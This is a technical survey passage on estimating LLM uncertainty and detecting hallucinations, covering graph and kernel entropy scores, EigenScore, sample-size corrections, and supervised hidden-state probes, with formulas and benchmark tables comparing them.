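*Generating with Confidence* responds to the clustering problem by not forcing a yes-or-no decision. In its example, a model names the city of which Zeus was the patron god. "Olympia" and "Corinth" are plainly different answers, but "Olympia" and "Greece" are neither the same nor wholly distinct. The method treats the $m$ sampled answers as the nodes of a graph and gives each pair a weight between 0 and 1. The weight is the average of the two entailment probabilities, $w_{ij} = (a_{ij} + a_{ji})/2$. The degree of an answer is its total similarity to all the samples, including itself:

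$$D_{ii} = \sum_j w_{ij}.$$

The simplest score, Deg, is the average dissimilarity over all pairs, and it has a counterpart for individual answers:

$$U_{\text{Deg}} = \frac{1}{m^2}\sum_i (m - D_{ii}), \qquad C_{\text{Deg}}(s_i) = \frac{D_{ii}}{m}.$$

Deg is a graded form of agreement. If the similarities are all 0 or 1, each answer's degree is the size of its cluster, and the running example gives $U_{\text{Deg}} = 1 - 46/100 = 0.54$. The confidence in an A answer is then 0.6, which is the agreement score with the answer itself counted as a vote.

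A second score, EigV, estimates the number of distinct meanings. It uses the eigenvalues $\lambda_k$ of the graph's normalised Laplacian, a matrix that describes how the nodes are connected:

$$L = I - D^{-1/2} W D^{-1/2}, \qquad U_{\text{EigV}} = \sum_{k=1}^{m} \max(0, 1 - \lambda_k).$$

When every similarity is 0 or 1, the matrix has one zero eigenvalue per cluster and the score equals the number of clusters, which is 3 in the running example. Intermediate similarities give fractional counts. For two answers with similarity $s$, the formula reduces to $2/(1+s)$, so the count falls from 2 for unrelated answers to 1.33 at a similarity of 0.5 and 1 for identical answers. Ten samples scored slightly above 2 on a TriviaQA question about the members of Pink Floyd and almost 6 on one about what killed the singer Kathleen Ferrier.

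A third score, eccentricity (Ecc), uses the Laplacian's eigenvectors to give each answer a position in space, then measures how far the answers lie from their centre. Each answer's distance from the centre serves as its individual score.

In the paper's tests, the choice between these formulas mattered less than the choice of similarity measure. Entailment worked better than absence of contradiction. For example, one model gave ten explanations of why the plague that struck Athens was so devastating, including "There's no cure" and "a large flock of birds". Few of them contradicted each other, so the contradiction-based score indicated low uncertainty even though most of the answers were useless.

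On 2023 models, the graph scores often matched or beat semantic entropy. When LLaMA-13B answered TriviaQA, the area under the rejection-accuracy curve was 85.3 for Deg and 79.2 for semantic entropy, compared with 61.2 for random refusal and 87.0 for perfect refusal. With LLaMA 2, semantic entropy scored slightly higher than Deg, 94.0 compared with 93.1.

### Kernel language entropy

Nikitin, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Kernel Language Entropy*, wanted to keep entropy as the measure while allowing for degrees of similarity. Semantic entropy separates "apple" from "granny smith" just as sharply as it separates "apple" from "house". Their method starts from the same kind of graph and turns it into a kernel, a matrix of similarities between answers. One of their two main choices is the heat kernel, which models similarity as heat spreading along the graph's edges for a time $t$:

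$$K = e^{-tL}, \qquad L = D - W.$$

They rescale the matrix so that its eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ sum to 1, and compute the entropy of those eigenvalues:

$$\text{KLE} = -\sum_i \lambda_i \ln \lambda_i.$$

Physicists call this quantity the von Neumann entropy. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) explains that a graph with many disconnected clusters has several large eigenvalues and therefore high entropy, while a fully connected graph has one dominant eigenvalue and low entropy.

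Semantic entropy is a special case of Nikitin and colleagues' measure. In the running example, the kernel for this case has entries of 1/10 for two answers in the same cluster and 0 otherwise. Its non-zero eigenvalues are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and their entropy is again 0.90. Nikitin and colleagues prove the general result and show that their measure can distinguish cases that semantic entropy scores equally.

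The extra flexibility requires choosing settings, including $t$. For two answers and $t = 1$, the heat kernel gives an entropy of 0.69 at similarity 0, 0.58 at 0.5 and 0.37 at 1, so even identical answers don't score zero. At $t = 5$, the score for a similarity of 0.5 drops to 0.04. Nikitin and colleagues choose $t$ either on a validation set or by adding edges to artificial graphs and ruling out values at which the entropy collapses too soon. The additional matrix calculations take negligible time compared with generating and comparing the answers.

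Another reason to doubt that graded similarity helps much with factual questions is that closely related answers can still exclude each other. KRAS G12C and KRAS G12D are similar names for similar proteins, but sotorasib targets only G12C. A score that discounts the disagreement because the names are alike would miss the error that Farquhar and colleagues used to define confabulation.

### Measuring the spread of hidden states

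Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *INSIDE*, measured the spread of the samples without comparing their texts. They sampled ten answers and recorded the hidden state at the last token of each one, in the model's middle layer. These vectors are meant to summarise the meaning of each answer. From the $K$ vectors they computed a matrix $\Sigma$ of the covariances between answers, and defined the EigenScore as

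$$E = \frac{1}{K}\ln\det(\Sigma + \alpha I) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\ln\lambda_i,$$

where $\lambda_i$ are the eigenvalues of $\Sigma + \alpha I$. The small constant $\alpha$, set to 0.001, keeps the logarithm finite when two vectors coincide. If the answers have similar vectors, most of the eigenvalues are close to zero and the score is very low. Diverse answers produce more large eigenvalues. For two vectors with variance 1, the score is about 0 if they are uncorrelated, −1.91 if their correlation is 0.99 and −3.11 if they are identical. Chen and colleagues justify the formula by the fact that the entropy of a Gaussian distribution depends on the log-determinant of its covariance matrix.

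Like an accuracy probe, EigenScore needs access to hidden states, but it doesn't need training or answers marked as correct or incorrect. It also needs all ten samples, so it takes as much computation to run as a sampling method. Chen and colleagues added a step that clips the most extreme activations near the model's output. They expected this to make overconfident models vary their answers more.

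EigenScore was tested on LLaMA models of 7 and 13 billion parameters and on OPT-6.7B, all from before 2024. Its AUROC exceeded that of a text-overlap measure by up to 0.056 on CoQA, a set of conversational questions about a passage, and by up to 0.089 on SQuAD. The models were given the source passages for both datasets, so these gains don't concern recall from memory. On TriviaQA, where most answers were one or two words, a score based on the token probabilities of a single answer did best. Semantic entropy was not among the baselines, so the results don't show whether EigenScore improves on it.

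### Why ten samples underestimate entropy

All the entropy formulas above are less accurate with small samples, which miss rare meanings. If a model spreads its answers evenly over ten meanings, the true entropy is 2.30, but ten samples will contain about 6.5 of those meanings on average, and the discrete estimate will average 1.77. The estimate falls furthest short on the questions where the model is most uncertain. Using a simple distribution in which a few meanings are common and the rest are rare, McCabe and colleagues calculate that ten samples should miss at least one meaning whenever there are more than four.

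Ecologists have the same problem when they estimate how many species live in a forest from a limited number of sightings. Their solution uses the number of species seen exactly once. If many meanings appear only once among the samples, there are probably others that haven't appeared yet. With $n$ samples, $k$ observed meanings and $f_1$ meanings seen once, the Good-Turing estimate of coverage and the matching estimate of the total number of meanings are

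$$\hat C = 1 - \frac{f_1}{n}, \qquad \widehat{|S|} = \frac{k}{\hat C} = \frac{kn}{n - f_1}.$$

If ten answers form clusters of six, three and one, coverage is 0.9 and the estimated number of meanings is 3.3. If they form one cluster of six and four of one, coverage is 0.6 and the estimate is 8.3.

The Chao-Shen estimator uses coverage to correct the entropy. Writing $\hat p_i$ for each cluster's share of the samples,

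$$\hat H = -\sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{\hat C \hat p_i \ln(\hat C \hat p_i)}{1 - (1 - \hat C \hat p_i)^n}.$$

The numerator scales each share down to reserve some probability for unseen meanings. The denominator is the chance that a meaning of that probability appears at least once in $n$ samples. Dividing by it gives more weight to the rare meanings that appeared, to make up for similarly rare ones that did not. The correction raises the first pattern's entropy from 0.90 to 1.06 and the second's from 1.23 to 1.84, which widens the gap between two questions with the same agreement score.

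The Good-Turing count fails when every sample has a different meaning, because its denominator becomes zero. McCabe and colleagues use EigV in that case, and otherwise take the larger of the two counts. They compared the estimators on five models with 3.8 to 12 billion parameters and four question sets, using the likelihood-weighted entropy of 100 samples as the reference. With ten samples, their hybrid had the smallest squared error in all 20 combinations. On SQuAD 2.0 with Mistral-7B, the error fell from 1.37 to 0.68. But their tests take the clusters as given. If the entailment model splits answers that belong together, the uncorrected entropy may already be too high, and the correction raises it further.

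### What the refinements gain

A more accurate estimate of entropy does not necessarily detect errors better, because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. McCabe and colleagues found that their corrected entropy ranked wrong answers above right ones more reliably than the other versions of semantic entropy, but two estimates of the number of meanings, EigV and their hybrid count, did better still. After they allowed for statistical noise, only these two and kernel language entropy could plausibly rank first.

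*Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* (Li and Du, 2026) reports AUROC for most of these scores on four instruction-tuned models of 1 to 12 billion parameters, with ten samples per question. The paper's own method lets an answer belong partly to several clusters, builds a kernel from those clusters, and replaces the usual entropy with Rényi entropy. Rényi entropy of order 2, $-\ln\sum_i\lambda_i^2$, gives less weight to rare meanings than the usual entropy does. The table averages the paper's results over the four models, and its first column also includes BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions.

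| Score | All four question sets | TriviaQA and Natural Questions | CoQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy, likelihood-weighted | 0.800 | 0.808 | 0.752 |
| Semantic entropy, discrete | 0.797 | 0.803 | 0.749 |
| Number of clusters | 0.791 | 0.798 | 0.743 |
| EigV | 0.782 | 0.792 | 0.715 |
| Ecc | 0.802 | 0.803 | 0.765 |
| Kernel language entropy | 0.808 | 0.805 | 0.773 |
| Deg | 0.814 | 0.812 | 0.786 |
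| Li and Du's Rényi score | 0.819 | 0.818 | 0.788 |

The new score improves on likelihood-weighted semantic entropy by 0.019 on average, and by 0.008 to 0.026 depending on the model. With the average gain, about two more in every hundred pairs of one wrong and one correct answer are ranked correctly. Much of the gain comes from CoQA, where the model answers from a passage. On TriviaQA and Natural Questions, which test recall, the gain is about 0.010, and kernel language entropy does slightly worse than the method it generalises.

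Deg, the average dissimilarity from 2023, comes within 0.005 of the new score, perhaps because the two formulas are closely related. With hard clusters, the order-2 Rényi entropy of the running example is $-\ln 0.46$ and Deg is $1 - 0.46$. Both decrease as the shared term, here 0.46, increases, so they would rank all questions identically. Li and Du use soft clusters and embeddings, which make the equivalence only approximate.

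Li and Du's choice of settings may also make the new score look better than it is. They picked order 2 after comparing six values for the smallest model, Llama-3.2-1B, on the same four question sets. With ordinary entropy instead, the method averaged 0.796 for that model, below the 0.801 of plain semantic entropy. With hard clusters, it averaged 0.794.

EigV was among the best scores in McCabe and colleagues' tests but the worst in this table. The similarity measure may explain the difference, since Li and Du gave every method the same similarity representations, which combine entailment with sentence embeddings. When they varied the mix for their own score on the smallest model, AUROC was 0.809 with an even blend, 0.804 with nearly pure entailment and 0.794 with nearly pure embeddings.

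*Improved Confidence Estimates for Black-Box Large Language Models* (2026) argues that there is no need to choose among these scores, and combines them into a single confidence score. The 20 answers sampled to compute one score can be reused to compute the others. The benefit of combining them is probably limited, because Xue and colleagues' trained network barely outperformed the best single formula.

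The number of samples matters more than the choice among the better formulas. In Li and Du's tests on the smallest model, the average AUROC of the Rényi score rose from 0.729 with three samples to 0.775 with five and 0.809 with ten, and was still 0.809 with fifty.

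## How supervised hidden-state probes are trained

An accuracy probe is trained on answers marked right or wrong, and then scores new ones. How well it works depends on which layer and token its hidden state comes from, and on how else the right and wrong answers in the training data differ.

### The training procedure

Researchers have the model answer a set of questions, then compare each answer with a reference answer to mark it correct or wrong. For every answer, they save the hidden state at one layer and one token position. Each training example is a vector $h$ of a few thousand numbers with a label $y$, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. They usually rescale each entry of the vector to have mean 0 and variance 1 across the training examples, so that entries with large values don't dominate.

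The standard classifier is logistic regression:

$$p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}.$$

The vector $w$ holds one weight per entry of the hidden state, and $b$ is a constant. The output $p$ estimates the probability that the answer is correct, so $1 - p$ serves as the error score. The language model stays fixed, and training adjusts only $w$ and $b$ to minimise

$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl[y_i \ln p_i + (1-y_i)\ln(1-p_i)\bigr] + \beta \lVert w \rVert^2.$$

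The first part of this loss is cross-entropy, which penalises confident mistakes heavily. If the probe gives an answer a 0.9 probability of being correct, cross-entropy is 0.11 when the answer is right and 2.30 when it is wrong.

The second part is an L2 penalty on large weights. With about 4,000 weights and perhaps 4,000 examples, logistic regression can separate the training answers by fitting coincidences, and the penalty discourages this. Software often expresses the penalty's strength as its inverse, called $C$. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026), which trained probes on 7,227 TriviaQA trials, set $C$ to 0.001, a strong penalty.

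Researchers also have to choose the layer and the penalty, using questions kept out of both fitting and the final score. *LUMOS* (2026), for example, fits a probe at every layer and keeps the layer with the highest AUROC on a separate development set. If researchers pick the best of 32 layers on the test questions, the score they report will be biased upward, because they selected the highest of 32 noisy scores. All answers to one question should also be in the same split, because otherwise the probe can score well by recognising questions from its training set.

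### P(IK) and the share of correct samples

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) trained Anthropic models to predict whether they could answer a question before they answered it. The target, called P(IK) for "probability that I know", is the chance that an answer sampled from the model at temperature 1 is correct. The models had between 800 million and 52 billion parameters and no instruction tuning.

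For each TriviaQA question, they sampled 30 answers and marked each one by comparing strings. If 20 were correct, the training set contained the question 20 times with the label "I know" and 10 times with the label "I don't know". The average cross-entropy for that question is

$$-\tfrac{20}{30}\ln p - \tfrac{10}{30}\ln(1-p),$$

which is lowest at $p = 20/30$. Training therefore pushes the output towards the share of correct samples. This method uses repeated sampling to create the labels, but once trained, the classifier needs only the question.

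The classifier was an extra output, or head, at the last token of the question. Kadavath and colleagues trained the whole language model along with the head, so P(IK) is not a probe of a fixed model. It may perform better than a probe trained on the original hidden states would have.

On new TriviaQA questions, the largest model's P(IK) separated questions with more than half of the samples correct from the rest with an AUROC of 0.864. It was well calibrated on these questions, but not on other kinds of task. P(IK) also depended on information in the prompt. It was 18% for a question about which state's rodeo hall of fame dates from 2013, and rose to 78% when a Wikipedia article on the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame came before the question. A longer prompt was not enough to raise P(IK), since hints copied from other problems lowered it in tests on maths problems.

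A high P(IK) doesn't always indicate knowledge. Kadavath and colleagues credit Owain Evans with the example of asking a model for a composite integer between 1 and 100. About three quarters of those integers are composite, so a model that picks an integer from that range at random has a P(IK) of about 0.75. P(IK) also gives every answer to a question the same score, so it can't distinguish a right sample from a wrong one.

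### Azaria and Mitchell's true-false classifier

Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, left the language model unchanged and trained a classifier on its hidden states. They suggested that the hidden state after a false sentence might reveal the error, even though the model has just written it, because false statements and true ones tend to have different continuations. Such errors can arise because a model writes one token at a time and can't take any back. In their example, a model writes that the town of Tiztoutine is in "the republic of", a common phrase in the names of African countries. Tiztoutine is in Morocco, which is not a republic, so no correct ending remains and the model writes "Niger".

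"The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying" uses a set of 6,084 statements, about half of them true, on cities, inventions, chemical elements, animals, companies and scientific facts. The statements on the first five topics come from sentence templates filled in from tables. The false ones use a value from another row, as in "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 34". ChatGPT wrote the scientific facts and their opposites, and two people checked them. The language models being probed only read these statements.

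The classifier was a neural network with three hidden layers of 256, 128 and 64 units. Azaria and Mitchell trained it on five topics and tested it on the sixth, so it couldn't succeed by memorising facts about a topic. Its average accuracy in classifying statements was 83.0% with hidden states from Meta's Llama 2 7B, ranging from 69% for chemical elements to 92% for cities. With Meta's older OPT-6.7B, the average was 71.0%. Asking OPT directly, with a few labelled examples in the prompt, gave about 54% accuracy.

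They also had OPT write 245 statements of its own, which three people checked. When a classifier trained on the ready-made statements was tested on these, its ranking carried over better than its probabilities did. Its AUROC was 0.761, but its accuracy was only 64%, because it tended to classify plausible sentences as true. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to about 0.88, a value chosen using 30% of the statements, increased accuracy on the rest to 71%.

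In *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?*, Servedio, De Bellis and colleagues (2025) repeated the main experiment and got nearly the same result, 82.8% for Llama 2. They also found from the original code that the classifier used the hidden state at the last token, which the 2023 paper did not state.

### Whether a linear probe is enough

Researchers have since proposed many probes with more complex designs. *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* (Lee, Seo and Lim, 2026) tested whether the extra complexity helps. It used Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B with three datasets: TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions (4,135 examples), and two sets of dialogue replies, HaluEval-Dialogue (20,000) and FaithDial (5,848). The datasets, not the models, supplied the answers, in pairs of one correct and one wrong. The probes used the hidden state at the last token.

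The mean shift in the title is the difference between the average hidden state for wrong answers and the average for correct ones:

$$\delta = \mu_{\text{wrong}} - \mu_{\text{correct}}.$$

Scoring each answer by $\delta \cdot h$ alone gave an average AUROC of 0.834 over the nine combinations of model and dataset. Logistic regression with a strong L2 penalty gave 0.952.

Correlations between entries of the hidden state explain most of this gap. Suppose one entry is higher on average for wrong answers but also varies a lot with the topic. A second entry varies with the topic in the same way but has the same average for right and wrong answers. The mean shift gives the second entry no weight. A better classifier subtracts the second entry from the first, which cancels the variation due to topic. Linear discriminant analysis generalises this by using the direction $\Sigma^{-1}\delta$, where $\Sigma$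 is the covariance of the hidden states within each class. A version that stabilises the estimate of $\Sigma$ scored 0.920, closing 73% of the gap.

Lee and colleagues then compared logistic regression with twelve more complex designs. Eleven scored between 0.680 and 0.890. The twelfth aligns hidden states from different datasets, so it has no single-dataset score. The table lists some results, averaged over the nine combinations.

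| Probe | One of the twelve? | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, best layer | No | 0.952 |
| Neural network with 256 units, best layer | No | 0.952 |
| CLAP, a published design that combines all layers | No | 0.928 |
| Azaria and Mitchell's network | No | 0.919 |
| Network that treats layers as steps in time | Yes | 0.890 |
| Three layers joined into one vector | Yes | 0.870 |
| Differences between adjacent layers | Yes | 0.810 |
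| Hidden state converted to vocabulary scores | Yes | 0.680 |

The twelve designs make for a weak comparison. Several discard most of the hidden state, including one that reduces the answer to twelve numbers, and Lee and colleagues describe them as controlled tests of particular ideas, not as competitors to the best published methods. The 256-unit network is a fairer test of whether a more flexible classifier helps, because it had access to the same hidden states as logistic regression. Its score never differed from that of logistic regression by more than 0.002.

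The paper also reports that removing the mean shift from the hidden states lowers AUROC to 0.499. A linear probe would give this result on any dataset, because once both classes have the same average, the logistic loss is lowest when every weight is zero, and the probe can't rank anything. The result therefore doesn't support the paper's claim that the shift is essential. The comparison between 0.834 and 0.952 is more informative. By that comparison, the shift accounts for about three quarters of the probe's performance above chance, which is less than the paper's word "overwhelmingly" suggests.

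The signal is also spread over many entries rather than held in a single "truth neuron". A probe restricted to 100 randomly chosen entries still scored 0.840, and one using 200 selected entries scored 0.933.

Simple baselines need proper regularisation. On instruction-tuned versions of the models, strengthening the regularisation of logistic regression by lowering $C$ from 1 to 0.001 raised its AUROC from 0.935 to 0.957. A new design that beats a weakly regularised probe by 0.02 may therefore be no better than a properly regularised one. However, these figures are for ready-made answers. In a small test, the mean-shift direction fitted to such answers did no better than chance on answers that Qwen wrote itself.

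### Which layer to use

Azaria and Mitchell did not know which layer would work best, so they tried five, from the middle layer to the last. They thought that layers near the input probably extract low-level information and that the last layer mostly serves to predict the next token. On ready-made statements, layers in or near the middle did best. With Llama 2, accuracy was 83.0% at layer 16 of 32 and 71.1% at the last layer. With OPT, it was 71.0% at layer 20 and 64.5% at the last. But on statements that OPT wrote, layer 28 did best, with an AUROC of 0.761 compared with 0.661 at layer 16. They had no explanation for the difference. A layer chosen on one kind of text may therefore be a poor choice for another.

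In Lee and colleagues' tests, the best layer was between 12 and 18, depending on the model and dataset. A fixed rule did slightly worse:

| Layer used for logistic regression | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| Best layer for each combination | 0.952 |
| Halfway through the model | 0.941 |
| Last | 0.918 |
| A quarter of the way through | 0.910 |

The middle layer is thus a reasonable default when there is no labelled data to spare for choosing a layer. Neighbouring layers perform similarly, so one can also train a probe at each of several good layers and average their outputs. Lee and colleagues did this with the five layers that scored best in cross-validation, which repeatedly holds out a different part of the training data. The average scored 0.954, only 0.002 above the best single layer, but it avoids relying on one layer. Ranking all the layers took about 30 seconds for 5,000 examples.

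### Which token to use

The hidden state at a token depends only on the text up to that point. A probe at the last token of the question, where Kadavath and colleagues placed their head, can therefore produce a score before the model writes anything, and a system could use that score to send a difficult question straight to a search engine. A probe at the last token of the answer can also use what the model wrote, so two answers to the same question can get different scores.

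If the answer is a full sentence, its last token may come well after the part that matters. In "The capital of France is Paris, which lies on the Seine", the exact answer token is "Paris". Probing that token avoids the trailing text, but the software first has to find the exact answer. Averaging the hidden states over all tokens requires no search, but it dilutes a signal that appears at only one token. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* adds another probe position, the first token after the answer, where the answer is complete and the model has not yet started on anything else.

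In *Learning Uncertainty from Sequential Internal Dispersion in Large Language Models*, Srey, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue that using only the last token's hidden state, or the average across tokens, loses information. In the false sentence "Praia is a city in Portugal, not a country", their measure of how much the hidden state varies between layers starts high and settles, then rises sharply at "Portugal". Their detector computes three numbers at every token, two for variation between layers and one for the entropy of the next-token probabilities, and passes the whole sequence to a small transformer.

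On TriviaQA, this detector had an AUROC of 0.893 with Llama-3.2-3B and 0.895 with Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 0.779 and 0.837 for Azaria and Mitchell's classifier. Using every token may account for some of the gain, but the detector also has different inputs and a different network, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of token position.

### What a probe may learn instead of truth

A probe learns whatever separates the two labels in its training data, which may have little to do with whether the model's answer is true. It could easily learn the difficulty of the topic instead. Suppose half of the questions are about geography, where the model is right 90% of the time, and half are about chemistry, where it is right 30% of the time. A probe that recognises only the topic has an AUROC of 0.81. Such a probe can be useful while the mix of questions stays the same, but it can't distinguish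 right answers from wrong ones within either topic.

One way to control for question difficulty is to use both right and wrong answers to the same questions. Servedio and colleagues sampled ten answers per TriviaQA question and kept only questions that the model got right about half the time, so knowing which questions are hard was of almost no use. When they trained and tested Azaria and Mitchell's classifier on this set, average accuracy was only 56% to 59%, depending on the layer and the model. This suggests that much of probes' usual success comes from question difficulty. But the selection also removed every question that the model reliably gets right or wrong, leaving the cases where its hidden states may hold the least information. The models, Llama 2 7B and OPT-6.7B, were also old by 2025.

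Kadavath and colleagues tested whether P(IK) measures only a question's general difficulty by comparing two 12-billion-parameter models, A and B, that differed only in their training text. They used 650 questions that only A answered correctly and 826 that only B did. A's average P(IK) was 0.463 on its own questions and 0.408 on B's, while B's was 0.477 on its own and 0.409 on A's. If P(IK) measured only general difficulty, both models should have had a higher average on the same set of questions. Instead, each model's average was higher on the questions that it alone answered correctly, though by only 5 to 7 percentage points.

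They also trained each model to predict the other's successes. For predicting B's successes, starting from B gave an AUROC of 0.872 and starting from A gave 0.846. For predicting A's successes, the starting model made no difference. P(IK) appears to contain some information specific to the model, but much of it would apply to any similar model.

The format of the text can also cause a probe to misclassify statements. *Truth is Universal* (2024) describes a linear classifier that failed on negated statements after training only on affirmative ones. Training on both kinds, even on a single topic, allowed it to work on other topics. The first classifier may have learned from sentences such as "Oranjestad is a city in Aruba" whether the two names belong together, which would give the wrong label for "Oranjestad is not a city in Aruba". *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) applies a similar test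 by transforming the statements but still using the layer chosen on the original ones. According to its subtitle, representations of truthfulness "rely on superficial resemblance".

To check whether a probe relies on answer length or other surface features, researchers train a classifier on those features alone. Lee and colleagues found that answer length gave an AUROC of at most 0.610, and that removing its effect changed their probe's score by no more than 0.003. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* used 202 surface features, which predicted the correctness of the model's second answer with an AUROC of only 0.585. The paper also trained probes at the third token of the question. A high score there would suggest a shortcut, because the model has processed too little of the question to determine its meaning.

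Azaria and Mitchell also tested whether the wording of the statements alone revealed the labels. They trained the same classifier on representations of the statements from BERT, an older language model, and it reached only 54% accuracy, which suggests that it did not. Such controls rule out only the features they include. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully exclude other differences between ready-made right and wrong answers.

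Another common check is to shuffle the labels. With random labels, Lee and colleagues' probe scored 0.500, which shows that the procedure doesn't produce high scores from noise. This check can't reveal whether a probe relies on a shortcut such as answer length or topic, because shuffling removes the labels' link to those features as well as any link to truth.

A more direct test is to change the hidden state and see whether the model's answers change. Lee and colleagues added multiples of the mean-shift direction at layer 18 of Qwen2.5-7B while it answered multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA. Accuracy rose when they shifted the hidden state one way and fell when they shifted it the other, a total difference of 5.8 percentage points. Ten random directions produced no such trend. This is evidence that the direction affects truthful answering in that model, but they tested only one model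 and one dataset.

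## Results when training and test questions are alike

A probe is most likely to do well when its training and test questions come from the same collection. Even then, published comparisons disagree about whether probes work better than sampling. In one 2024 study, semantic entropy had an AUROC about 0.10 higher than a probe, while in another from the same year, supervised classifiers scored 0.04 to 0.22 higher than semantic entropy. The studies differ in how they built each estimator, which answers they scored and how they judged whether those answers were correct, and each of these choices can change the ranking.

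### Two comparisons from 2024

Farquhar and colleagues compared semantic entropy with an accuracy probe called embedding regression. They modelled the probe on P(IK), but left the language model unchanged and trained a logistic regression on its final hidden state to predict whether the model had answered the question correctly. They used five question sets, four factual and one of elementary maths problems, with 400 training and 400 test questions from each. They tested six models of 7 to 70 billion parameters on all five sets, which gave 30 combinations of task and model.

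Semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.687 for the probe and 0.698 for a third method, P(True). In P(True), the prompt contains the model's own sampled answers and a question about whether the most likely one is true, and the probability of "true" serves as the confidence. Semantic entropy's AUROC stayed between 0.78 and 0.81 for every model family and size.

Farquhar and colleagues then trained the probe on one question set and tested it on another, and its performance fell further. Semantic entropy doesn't have this problem because it has no training set. But it had already outperformed the probe when training and test questions were alike, so unfamiliar questions can't explain the main result.

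A probe can in principle detect mistakes that a model repeats every time, which semantic entropy cannot. Since the probe still did worse, they infer that confabulations must be one of the main kinds of error.

That inference holds only if the probe was good, and there are two reasons to doubt that it was. The hidden state of Mistral-7B, one of the model families they used, has 4,096 entries, which gives the probe about ten times as many weights as training examples. Its results therefore depend heavily on the penalty for large weights. Lee and colleagues also found that the last layer is rarely the best one to probe. The comparison probably understates what a probe can do, though it is unclear by how much.

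Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty Estimation and Quantification for LLMs*, found the opposite ranking. They trained random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees, to predict whether an answer was correct. One version used only token probabilities and entropies. A second added the model's hidden states. A third used the same kinds of input, but took them from a different language model that read the question and answer. This version also works when the model that wrote the answer is closed.

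The table gives their AUROC on TriviaQA.

| Estimator | Gemma-7B | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.847 | 0.678 | 0.826 |
| Best untrained score from token probabilities | 0.862 | 0.773 | 0.853 |
| Classifier on token probabilities | 0.866 | 0.811 | 0.861 |
| Classifier on token probabilities and hidden states | 0.882 | 0.897 | 0.874 |
| The same, with another model reading the answer | 0.879 | 0.925 | 0.843 |

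The classifier with hidden states beat semantic entropy for all three models, but most of its lead on Gemma and Llama 3 did not come from the hidden states. Adding hidden states to the classifier trained on token probabilities raised AUROC by 0.016 for Gemma and 0.013 for Llama 3. The best untrained token score was only about 0.02 lower than the full classifier.

The untrained scores did much worse on Llama 2's answers than on those of the other two models, while the classifiers with hidden states did better. Gemma's hidden states also predicted the correctness of Llama 2's answers better than Llama 2's own did, even though Gemma's states don't contain Llama 2's private uncertainty. Liu and colleagues suggest that Gemma encodes better knowledge about how uncertain these answers are. The classifier may also have learned features of the answers' text that happened to correlate with their marks.

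Liu and colleagues give a theoretical reason for looking inside the model. Suppose a classifier predicts a label $Y$ from an input $X$ and minimises cross-entropy perfectly. Its output is then $f^*(X) = P(Y=1 \mid X)$, and

$$Y \perp X \mid f^*(X),$$

which means that once the output is known, the input says nothing more about the label. A language model trains to predict the next token, not to predict whether its answer is correct. Its output probabilities therefore need not capture everything its hidden states contain about correctness. The argument shows that extra information may exist. The gains in the table, from 0.013 to 0.086, are a better guide to how much of it a classifier can use.

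They also call their approach an upper bound on how well unsupervised methods can perform. Their own results contradict this, since an untrained token score reached 0.853, higher than the 0.843 scored by the classifier that read Llama 3's answers through another model. A trained classifier is limited by its inputs and training data, and their classifier was not given the spread of sampled answers.

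### A shared benchmark in 2026

*OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 detectors on the same generated answers. The answers came from four instruction-tuned models of 3 to 14 billion parameters, run on 17 datasets, and a 70-billion-parameter model, run on seven of them. Each model wrote one main answer per question and five further samples at temperature 1. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini compared the main answer with the reference answers and marked it correct, hallucinated or an abstention. The study left out the abstentions. Supervised detectors trained on 60% of each dataset. The TriviaQA test set had 1,964 answers, which implies roughly 5,900 training examples, about 15 times as many as Farquhar and colleagues used.

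The benchmark's descriptions of two detectors are misleading. A semantic entropy probe, as Kossen and colleagues defined it, predicts whether semantic entropy is high and needs no correctness labels. Li and colleagues list their version as supervised by semantic entropy, but their appendix describes a logistic regression with a target of 1 for a hallucinated answer and 0 for a correct one. This makes it an accuracy probe, so the benchmark has no results for a true semantic entropy probe. They list MIND as unsupervised because the original method creates its own labels, but they trained their version on correctness labels because the original labelling procedure was tied to its source data.

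Reclassifying these detectors changes how to interpret a main finding of the paper, that more access to a model does not guarantee better detection. That finding is based partly on averages over families of detectors. For Llama-3.1-8B, detectors that use internal states averaged 0.69 over all datasets, and detectors that use only text averaged 0.68. But within the internal-state family, the four accuracy probes that read hidden states directly scored between 0.76 and 0.78, while the other four detectors scored between 0.57 and 0.62. Three of those lower-scoring detectors were not ordinary accuracy probes, and the fourth was trained on the marks but used only a summary of attention and of changes between layers.

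TriviaQA best fits the question here because the model has to answer from memory. In the table, SAPLMA is Li and colleagues' version of Azaria and Mitchell's classifier, and perplexity measures how improbable the tokens of the main answer were. Self-evaluation means asking the model whether its answer is correct.

| Detector | Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B | Qwen3 14B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
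| SelfCheckGPT, NLI version | 0.845 | 0.920 | 0.836 | 0.826 | 0.720 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.791 | 0.709 | 0.715 | 0.714 | 0.702 |
| Perplexity | 0.831 | 0.910 | 0.757 | 0.780 | 0.788 |
| Self-evaluation | 0.762 | 0.878 | 0.781 | 0.861 | 0.858 |
| SAPLMA | 0.827 | 0.917 | 0.854 | 0.866 | 0.871 |
| MIND, trained on correctness | 0.860 | 0.869 | 0.895 | 0.886 | 0.865 |
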